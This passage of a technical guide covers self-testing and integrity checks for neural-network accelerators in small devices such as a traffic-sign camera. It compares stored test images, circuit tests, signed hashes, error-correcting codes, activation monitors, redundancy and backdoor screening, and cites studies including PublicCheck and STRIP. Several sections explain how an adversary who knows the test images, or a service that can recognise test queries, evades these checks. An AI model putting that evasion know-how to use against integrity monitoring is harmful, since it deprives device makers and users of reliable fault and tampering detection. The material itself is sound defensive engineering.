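Another way to avoid separate test frames is to add known objects to the live picture. In the US patent application *Safety Monitor for Image Misclassification*, Kwong, Chan and colleagues (2020) propose enlarging each picture and placing the objects in the extra space, where they don't cover anything in the scene. The accelerator processes the enlarged picture as usual. A monitor then checks whether the network classified the added objects correctly and estimates how likely it is that the network misclassified the rest of the picture.

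The main advantage of adding test objects to live frames is fast detection, since every frame can include a test. The objects also need little storage. A strip that makes a 4K frame 10% wider has room for ten objects of 200 by 200 pixels, which take up 1.2 MB in total, compared with 24.9 MB for one complete test frame. If inference time grows in proportion to the number of pixels, each frame takes about 10% longer to process. Kwong and colleagues also describe a mode that adds the objects only under certain conditions, which would reduce this slowdown but delay detection.

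The method suits networks that find several objects in one picture, but the example camera gives each picture a single label, so an extra sign would interfere with its normal work.

Even with a suitable network, the strip tests only part of the calculation. In simulations by Sun and colleagues, hardware Trojans in one type of layer caused far more errors when they affected the centre of the picture than its edges. A test that uses objects at the edge could easily miss a fault that affects only the centre. The surrounding live picture can also slightly change the scores of the added objects, so the device would have to compare labels or allow a tolerance instead of using an exact signature.

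Kwong and colleagues suggest choosing the objects partly by how often they appear in live pictures. This could leave rare but important objects out of a safety test, so the maker should add some of them. The patent application contains a design but doesn't establish how many faults it would detect.

### Comparing image tests with circuit tests

A periodic circuit test can find some faults much sooner than stored images can. The accelerator in *Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays* tests its grid of multipliers each time it loads a block of weights. The first test input is all ones, so each column should output the sum of its weights. The accelerator compares the output with a precomputed sum. A wire stuck at 1 gives the right result whenever the correct bit is 1, so the second input reverses every bit of the expected output. Two more tests check the circuits that match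 inputs to weights and pass the inputs along the grid.

The four tests lengthened the running time of three image classifiers by 0.5% to 2%. A device that spent 2% of its inference time on stored images instead could run one for every 50 live pictures, so at 15 live pictures per second it would need 17 minutes to get through 299 test images. The circuit test checks the whole grid many times in the time it takes to process one picture, and can detect a permanent fault before the accelerator uses the affected block. It also identifies the faulty column, and it doesn't disturb the weights, so normal work continues immediately afterwards.

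In simulations with ResNet-50, the tests exposed 88.7% of the possible stuck-at faults by the end of the first layer and 94.2% by the end of the network. The results for the other two networks were almost the same. The six images that Ruospo and colleagues designed for a graphics processor exposed a similar share of faults in its multipliers in 0.35 milliseconds, without any extra circuitry. A company that can't change its accelerator may therefore still be able to test the multipliers thoroughly, although the results don't show which method is better because the two studies used different hardware.

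Other circuit tests interrupt normal work for longer. Intel's In-Field Scan can occupy a processor core for up to 200 milliseconds, enough time for the example camera to run 100 test images. A pause that long may be acceptable at startup or on a processor with a spare core, but not during an urgent task.

| Test | Time needed | Interruption | What it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 stored images on the example camera | 0.6 s | None if the images run in the gaps between live pictures | The network's answers, and so every part that affects them for those images |
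| Circuit test of the multiplier grid | 0.5–2% of running time | Four clock cycles for each block of weights | The multiplier grid with the current weights |
| Intel In-Field Scan | Under 0.2 s per core | The core stops other work | The circuits of a processor core |

The grid test doesn't cover the most damaging Trojans that Sun and colleagues simulated, which were outside the multiplier grid. A few stored images would catch those Trojans if they were active during the test. The simulations used to evaluate the grid test covered permanent circuit faults, not Trojans or altered weights. If the maker calculates the expected sums from the original weights, the test may reveal some altered weights, but two changes in the same column can cancel out in the first two tests.

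A maker who can choose the accelerator does best to use both kinds of test. The circuit test can run continuously and catch broken multipliers within a fraction of a second, while stored images check the complete path from weights to answer at startup and between live pictures. A maker with a finished chip and very little memory should start with a couple of dozen sensitive images and fill any remaining space with random ones.

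## Protecting the test and covering what it misses

Someone who can change a device's network may also be able to change its self-test, and some changes to the network don't affect its answers to the stored images. The maker therefore has to protect the test and add other checks for changes the test can't detect.

### What the test has to trust

A pass is meaningful only if the images, the reference answers, the comparison code and the alarm path are all intact.

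| Part | How it can hide a problem | Protection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | Someone swaps in images whose answers haven't changed | The maker's signature | A signature check at startup |
| Reference answers | Someone replaces them with the altered network's answers | One signature for the answers, images and network together | A new signed package for every update |
| Comparison code | It reports a pass whatever the answers are | Signed startup, or a separate chip for the comparison | Startup time, or an extra part |
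| Alarm path | The alarm never reaches the rest of the device | Keep the function off until a pass arrives | A lost message switches off a healthy device |

To sign the test, the maker calculates a cryptographic hash, a short number that changes unpredictably if even one bit of the data changes. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash is 32 bytes long however much data it covers. The maker then signs the hash with a private key. The device checks the signature with the matching public key, which it keeps in memory that nobody can rewrite. The device should also refuse any package older than its current one, because an outdated package still has a valid signature.

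Secure boot applies the same check to software when the device starts. A small, permanent program in the chip runs first, and each program checks the signature of the next one before starting it.

The test's own data is small enough to protect well. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument for an on-chip monitor, which needs only a few kilobytes on the chip itself, while a network's weights can fill hundreds of megabytes of ordinary memory. Adding two extra copies of the monitor's decision circuit, with a majority vote, would increase the area of even the smallest accelerator considered in the paper by less than 4%. The reference labels for 30 test images take up 30 bytes, so a maker can easily store several copies in separate memory.

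Rahaman and colleagues also acknowledge that a hardware Trojan could bypass any monitor on the same chip. A maker who doesn't trust the accelerator should compare the answers on a separate chip, preferably from another supplier.

The example camera should keep sign recognition off until it receives a passing test result. If recognition stayed on until an alarm arrived, one cut wire could block every alarm and hide the failures. The maker can also store a deliberately wrong reference answer for one extra image. If the comparison ever fails to report that mismatch, it isn't working.

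### Why a known test set is weaker evidence against an adversary

The detection formula assumes that the change to the network does not depend on which test images were chosen. This is reasonable for a fault such as a worn memory cell. If a random fault changes 10% of the example camera's answers, 30 random images detect it 96% of the time. But an adversary who knows those 30 images can confine the changes to other pictures, and the camera will pass every time. If the adversary knows only 25 of the images, the other five still detect the change 41% of the time.

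*PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) measured how a leak affects sensitive samples, the generated images proposed by He and colleagues. Wang and colleagues assumed that an adversary had obtained 1,000 samples per class. The altered network then gave the expected answers to more than 80% of sensitive samples, which made them about as weak a test as random pictures.

Loading the test set after manufacture hides it from anyone who works on the chip's design or production. In *Post-Deployment Trust Evaluation in Wireless Cryptographic ICs* (2012), Jin, Maliuk and Makris tried this on a design for a chip that encrypts and transmits messages. The owner loads a 64-bit test input and the range of acceptable results into the finished chip. During the test, the chip measures two currents in its transmitter and checks whether they are in that range.

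Jin and colleagues simulated 1,000 chips with each of two hardware Trojans that leak the encryption key. When the Trojans were active, the test detected 97.2% of one type and all of the other type. It flagged only 0.1% to 0.2% of chips whose Trojan was still inactive. Inactive Trojans had no visible effect on the currents, so the owner has to keep repeating the test.

For the example camera, late loading would take an extra production step and 207 kB of rewritable memory for 30 images. Someone who buys a finished camera might still extract the images. If each camera has its own set, that leak doesn't weaken the tests in other cameras. The maker can also replace the images with every software update, so an alteration designed to pass the old set is tested against new ones.

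The test should also resemble the accelerator's normal work. If the device sent a "test mode" signal, a Trojan could stay inactive whenever the signal was on. It is safer to pass stored images through the same memory buffer as live images, at unpredictable times.

### PublicCheck and challenges from a remote verifier

A remote verifier can send new images for every test and compare the answers itself, so the device never holds the reference answers. PublicCheck does this for networks that run as cloud services. An independent, trusted server makes the images and records the healthy network's labels. Anyone with ordinary access to the service can obtain a few of these images, submit them as normal requests and compare the returned labels with the recorded ones. If even one label differs, the network has changed.

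The server makes the images with an autoencoder, a pair of networks that turn a picture into a compact code and rebuild a picture from the code. The process has five steps:

1. Encode an ordinary picture.
2. Search for the smallest change to the code that makes the healthy classifier give the rebuilt picture a different label. This locates the decision boundary.
3. Choose a random change of about that size and rebuild the picture, which ends up close to the boundary on one side or the other.
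4. Keep the result only if it looks similar enough to ordinary pictures of its class. About one in four does.
5. Record the healthy classifier's label.

The search needs the classifier's outputs but not its weights, and its random changes can produce a practically unlimited number of images. Less randomness keeps the images closer to the boundary but takes more computation. The table shows the average detection rates for backdoored networks, using test images without the trigger, and the time to make one CIFAR-10 image on a graphics processor.

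| Randomness | 1 image | 2 images | 3 images | 5 images | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 65.1% | 95.7% | 97.9% | 100% | 7.8 s |
| 0.05 (default) | 59.0% | 94.9% | 96.8% | 100% | 2.1 s |
| 0.10 | 44.5% | 87.9% | 90.4% | 95.5% | 1.3 s |
| 0.50 | 30.3% | 53.4% | 66.4% | 84.3% | 0.6 s |

Random ordinary pictures detected the backdoored networks only 10% to 20% of the time. At the default setting, one test image detected them 59% of the time. Two images did better than the 83% expected if their chances of detection were independent. Perhaps images on opposite sides of a decision boundary complement each other, because a shift in the boundary that leaves one image's label unchanged can flip the other's.

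Wang and colleagues also removed 20% of the weights from a CIFAR-10 network. Two PublicCheck images detected the change 98% of the time, compared with 84.4% for two sensitive samples. The researchers did not test hardware Trojans or physical devices.

The method works only if the service can't distinguish test images from ordinary requests. Otherwise, it could answer the tests with a healthy copy of the network. In one experiment, a detector recognised over 91% of test images with pixel-by-pixel changes but fewer than 2.3% of PublicCheck's. However, Hoque and colleagues later found that generated test images are often recognisable, which casts doubt on this protection.

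A car maker could test its cameras in a similar way. If a server sent five new images a day to each of 100,000 cars, each car would receive 35 kB a day and spend 10 milliseconds running its network on them. Making 500,000 PublicCheck images at 2.1 seconds each would keep one graphics processor busy for 12 days, so cars would have to share images. If 100 cars shared each set, making a day's images would take about three hours.

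Ordinary pictures don't need this extra computation. Testing with five new ones a day would detect a change rate of 10% with 97.5% probability within a week, even if an adversary knew every image stored in the car. The car still needs its own stored test for days when it has no connection.

### Checking the weights directly

Of the checks that can be added to an image test, verifying a signed hash of the weights takes the least time. If the example camera's network took up 1 MB and its processor could hash 50 MB per second, the check would take 20 milliseconds, as long as running ten test images. Changing a single bit of the weights changes the hash, even if it has no effect on any answer, so the check detects a backdoor added to the stored weights after approval, whether or not the backdoor affects the answers on clean images.

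A hash covers only the copy of the weights that the device reads, so it misses damage that occurs inside the accelerator after the weights are loaded, as in the pulse experiments of Kučerák and colleagues. Wang and colleagues point out that a dishonest operator can also report a false hash.

An altered circuit also leaves the hash unchanged. An image test can catch altered weights or circuits because the network's answer depends on both, but only if the alteration changes the answer to a stored image.

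Error-correcting codes can repair flipped bits as well as detect them. The device stores extra bits, called parity bits, that it calculates from the data. A common code adds 8 parity bits to every 64 bits of data, which takes 12.5% more memory, and can correct one flipped bit in each group.

Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, avoid the extra memory by hiding the parity bits in the weights. They first flip bits in one layer at a time to find the most fragile layers. For random errors, they usually protect the top three to five bits of each weight in about 20% to 40% of the network, and hide the parity bits in the lowest bits of the other layers. Each group of 48 protected bits has 88 parity bits, which can correct up to 12 errors. If 12% of the bits flip, a group contains about six errors on average. To defend against deliberate flips, they can use a secret key to scatter neighbouring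 weights across different groups so that concentrated damage doesn't overwhelm any of them.

With 12% of bits flipped in the protected layers, ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.1% to 93.1%. Without protection, its accuracy was already no better than chance with 8% of bits flipped. A protected vision transformer lost 7.7 percentage points at 12%. The results for the protected networks are for cases where the layers containing the parity stayed intact. When errors also affected those layers, ResNet-18's accuracy was 89.3%.

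SANAI also corrected deliberate damage. After 500 carefully chosen flips, ResNet-18 was 10.1% accurate without protection and 94.9% with it. But on ImageNet, the same type of network was still only 1.5% accurate with protection, because only a tenth of its weights were protected.

A small circuit can check the parity as weights travel to the accelerator. In a chip design with 64 multipliers, it added 0.41% to the area, caused no delay and detected all single-bit flips. The circuit only reports errors, so software has to repair them. Rahaman and colleagues tested bit flips but didn't test altered circuits. They don't claim the key gives a cryptographic guarantee, so the maker still needs a signature to guard against deliberate replacement of the network. Hiding the parity changes the weights slightly, so the maker should do it before calculating the hash and recording the reference answers.

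### Monitoring the accelerator during normal work

An activation monitor tracks the outputs of the network's inner layers while the network processes live pictures. In *BARE-AI*, counters in the accelerator record statistics for each layer, such as the average output and the share of outputs near zero. A small classifier compares these statistics with a profile from the healthy network to detect changes.

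The monitor detected flipped weight bits in three ImageNet classifiers with 88% to 96% accuracy. Accuracy depended heavily on which bits had flipped. For weights stored as 32-bit floating-point numbers, it was 95% to 98% for the bits that set a number's scale, but only 70% to 75% for the less significant bits. The monitor would add less than 3% to energy use, less than 4% to chip area and about 10% to inference time. Using only 20 counters reduces the added inference time to about 6%.

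The detection rates come from a large classifier running in software, while the overhead figures are for a much smaller one designed for the chip, so they don't show that a maker can achieve both together. The monitor also raises false alarms. With a single flipped bit, it detected 91.3% of cases and had a false-alarm rate of 4.2%. If that rate applied to every picture, a healthy camera processing 15 pictures a second would give about 38 false alarms a minute. A more basic problem is that activation statistics detected Trojans no better than chance in a 2026 evaluation.

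Redundancy checks the circuits more directly by having several of them do the same calculation. Copying everything is expensive, so Sun and colleagues protect only the parts where their simulated hardware Trojans did the most harm, in the classification, ReLU6 and max-pooling layers. They tested two versions:

- In the first, three copies of each protected unit calculate every result and the majority wins. This added 6% to 10% to the chip area, compared with 99% for protecting every unit.
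- In the second, two spare units recalculate the results of the working units, one after another. If a working unit disagrees with them, a backup replaces it. This added only 0.2% to 0.4% to the area. Checking all the protected units takes up to 148 clock cycles, or about 1.5 microseconds at 100 MHz.

The worst single Trojan caused a total error rate of 100% in the unprotected accelerator, 9% to 14% with three voting copies, and 5% to 14% with the rotating check. Without a Trojan, the rate was 4% to 9%. The attacker's best remaining targets were units left unprotected, where a Trojan does less damage.

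Redundancy can catch a triggered Trojan while it is acting, because the units compare results on live pictures. But if most of the units contain the same Trojan, they will outvote the clean one. The units will also agree on a wrong answer if they all receive the same corrupted weights. A company that buys a finished accelerator can't add this protection.

### Finding a backdoor in the approved network

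An approved network that already contains a backdoor passes both the hash check and the image test, because the signed hash and the reference answers come from that network. The maker has to look for backdoors before release.

The maker can search the network for a pattern that changes many pictures to the same label. *Neural Cleanse* introduced such a method in 2019, but Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) note in *STRIP* that large triggers can evade it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no practical examination can guarantee to find every backdoor. The maker should therefore also control the training data and software, or train the network in-house.

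A Trojan already present in the reference device is easier to guard against, because the maker can calculate the reference answers on a separate computer that reproduces the device's arithmetic. If the device gives different answers, the maker should investigate before shipping it.

After release, screening live pictures can provide some protection against a backdoor that the examination missed. STRIP overlays each incoming picture with several others and runs the network on the mixtures. The labels of a clean picture usually vary with the overlay, whereas a strong trigger keeps forcing the same label. STRIP measures this with entropy, averaged over *N* mixtures:

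*H* = (1/*N*) × sum over the mixtures of (−Σ *yᵢ* log₂ *yᵢ*)

where *yᵢ* is the probability that the network gives to class *i*. If the network is torn equally between two classes, a mixture's entropy is 1. If it gives one class 99% and another 1%, the entropy is 0.081, which was also the alarm threshold for the traffic-sign network in the study. The maker sets the threshold with clean pictures, so a trigger isn't needed for this step.

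With thresholds that flagged 1% of clean pictures, STRIP missed between 0% and 1.85% of pictures with triggers. For the traffic-sign network, it missed none of 2,000 pictures with triggers, and ten overlays were enough, adding 6.1 milliseconds to an inference time of 4.6 milliseconds. The example camera would need about 20 extra milliseconds per picture, which fits into the 67 milliseconds between pictures. However, at 15 pictures a second, a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about nine false alarms a minute, so the camera should ignore the suspicious picture rather than shut down.

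Gao and colleagues acknowledge that STRIP may miss a trigger that works only on certain classes, such as one that affects stop signs but no others. The repeated runs can also be too slow for a small device. *CLEANN* (Javaheripi, Samragh and colleagues, 2020) presents a lighter method that looks for unusual fine patterns in the picture and unusual features inside the network. It needs a small set of clean pictures but no labels, and uses custom hardware to run quickly. It reduced the success rate of several backdoor triggers to 0% with little loss of accuracy on clean pictures. These results are several years old, so a maker should test either method against current backdoors before relying on it.

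### Choosing a combination for a small device

The table shows what each check can be expected to detect, assuming that the check itself is intact.

| Check | Weights altered in storage | Bits flipped during use | Circuit change that affects clean images | Triggered hardware Trojan | Backdoor in the approved network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored images | If a stored image's answer changes | If a later test shows a changed answer | If active during the test | No, unless it has side effects | No |
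| Signed hash at startup | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Error-correcting code or keyed parity | Mainly random errors | Yes, within the code's limits | No | No | No |
| Activation monitor | Often, for bit flips | Often | Possible but untested | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Selective redundancy | No | No, if the error is in the weights | Yes, in protected units | Yes, in protected units while active | No |
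| Screening of live pictures | Only pictures that trigger a backdoor | No | No | Possible but untested | Often, for triggers that work on every class |
| Examination before release | No | No | Only if already present | Rarely | Sometimes |

For a small device with a third-party accelerator, the best combination is a signed hash checked at startup and a set of stored test images. The hash detects changes to the stored weights, including backdoors that no clean image would reveal. The images detect damage in the accelerator and errors that arise after the weights are loaded. For the example camera, this takes a few hundred kilobytes of storage and well under a tenth of a second at startup.

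Other pairs suit particular risks. A device that runs for months without restarting needs error-correcting memory and stored images to run between live pictures. If the network comes from an outside supplier, the device maker should examine it before release and, if there is enough computing time, screen live pictures for triggers. A company that designs its own accelerator can combine the rotating redundancy check with stored images, which also cover the parts without spare units.
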